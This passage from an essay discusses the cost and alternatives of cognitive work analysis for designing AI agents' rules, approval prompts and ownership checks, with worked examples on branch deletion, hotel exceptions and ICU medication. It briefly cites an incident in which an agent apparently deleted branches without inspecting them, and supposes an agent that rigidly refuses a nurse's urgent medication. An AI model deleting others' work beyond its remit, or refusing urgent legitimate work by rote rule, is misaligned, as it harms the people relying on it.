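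The researchers would then measure how many of those decisions reached the right person, how well that person decided and how many unnecessary questions the agent asked. Suppose 60% of the decisions reached the right person under the simple rule and 75% under the analysis. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 150 decisions under each.

Several teams would have to build models, because an experiment with only one team would partly measure that team's skill. The people writing the simple rule should also get as much time and as many interviews as the analysts. Otherwise, a win for CWA might only show that two days of talking to staff is useful.

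### The cost of an analysis

Naikar writes that CWA is hard to learn and to perform well, and that this has hampered its adoption. Irons and colleagues similarly write that formal task analysis in general can take more time and expertise than a small project has. Experts' time is scarce too. The biological curators in the CSIRO trial were so busy that the researchers replaced individual interviews with a group session and observation.

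Whether the cost is reasonable depends on the alternative. Cornelissen calls CWA with the strategies diagram a low-cost way to evaluate designs for road intersections, and it is cheaper than building an intersection to see what drivers do. But a team that can change an agent's rules in five minutes can test a design much more cheaply by trying it, at least where a mistake does little harm.

Suppose two analysts spend three eight-hour days each on a task and interview four experts for two hours each. That takes 48 hours of analysts' time and 8 hours of experts' time, or 56 hours in all. If the resulting rule saves five minutes each time the agent does the task, the company recovers the time after 672 runs. That takes about seven working weeks at 20 runs a day, but almost 13 years at one run a week. Preventing a serious loss could justify the analysis much sooner. Pooling several analysts'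 models would improve the result but multiply the hours.

A general-purpose agent makes this harder because its tasks keep changing. It may file receipts one day and compare suppliers the next, which leaves too little time to draw a decision ladder for each new request. *Work Representations for Evaluating and Modeling Human-Machine Systems* (Billman, 2014) distinguishes routine work, where people can mostly reuse earlier solutions, from generative work, where they have to combine smaller pieces into something new. Detailed, step-by-step models suit routine work, while abstract models, including those of CWA, suit generative work because they describe the requirements any solution has to meet. However, abstract models may leave out a detail that turns out to be critical.

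By this reasoning, a company should put most of its effort into the abstraction hierarchy, which it can reuse across tasks. If the model of a code repository records that only a branch's owner can approve deleting it, the harness can enforce that limit whether the agent is tidying up, preparing a release or doing a task nobody has requested before. The company can build decision ladders only for tasks that are frequent or could cause serious harm. It still has to update the hierarchy, since a new policy or a reorganisation can make the recorded values and owners out of date.

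### Cheaper methods

Hierarchical task analysis is a common alternative. The analyst breaks a goal into smaller goals and steps, then uses an error-prediction method such as SHERPA to find out what could go wrong at each step. *AI Agents and Human Performance*, an article by Human Reliability, a consultancy that offers this kind of analysis, proposes extending it to AI. The analyst would mark which steps belong to the person and which to the AI system, then look for failures such as invented facts, excessive trust in a recommendation, or a person who can't take over in time. The article doesn't report any test of the extended method.

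For the branch clean-up, an analyst using this approach would ask how a deletion could go wrong. "The agent deletes a colleague's branch" is a fairly obvious answer, and it leads to the ownership check without a five-level model. Analysts using the method also look directly for ordinary errors, such as a misread receipt, that involve no conflict of values. The method is weaker when the agent chooses its own steps, because an analyst might assume that the agent inspects each branch before deleting it, which the agent in Anthropic's incident apparently didn't do.

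Billman proposes another simple tool, a grid that lists the functions of the work down the side and the information each one needs or changes across the top. The designer makes a similar grid for a device and compares the two. For a hotel exception, the manager needs the bill, the cap, the remaining budget and the traveller's reason. An approval prompt that shows the bill, the cap and the name of a software tool leaves out the budget and the reason, and adds a fact the manager doesn't need. A designer could check such a prompt in minutes, but the grid doesn't show whether the manager should be the one deciding.

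Teams can also combine these methods. *Integrating Task- and Work Domain-Based Work Analyses in Ecological Interface Design* (Jamieson, Miller and colleagues, 2007) describes a petrochemical display that draws on several kinds of work analysis, and Jamieson's experiment suggests that operators benefit from both task and work domain information. A team could start by analysing the steps and their likely errors, and build a hierarchy only if it finds that several people or values should influence the same decision.

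### Could a language model draft the models?

A language model could reduce the work of an analysis by reading a company's policies and manuals and drafting an abstraction hierarchy or a decision ladder. The draft could be fluent and correctly laid out but still poor, so it would need the same checks as a novice's work, including comparison with a reference model and with a second draft that the language model produced from scratch. Several drafts from one language model would be a poor substitute for several analysts, because the drafts would probably all omit the same things.

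The bigger difficulty is that a draft based on documents would miss whatever the documents leave out. Human Reliability's article describes a project in intensive care units, where nurses sometimes gave urgent medication without a prescription because no doctor was available. This broke the hospital's rules, but experienced nurses judged that for some drugs, waiting was riskier. The analysts saw that a sensible design would let the nurse record the drug and immediately prompt a doctor to review it. The nurses replied that nobody could build this into the system, because managers would try to stop the practice if they knew about it.

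A language model working from the hospital's rules would record that only a doctor can authorise medication, and an agent built on that analysis would refuse the nurse or make the patient wait. A human analyst could make the same mistake, but might avoid it if the nurses trust the analyst enough to explain what they do. It therefore makes sense for a language model to write the first draft, which analysts already base mainly on documents, and to use the time saved for interviews and observation.
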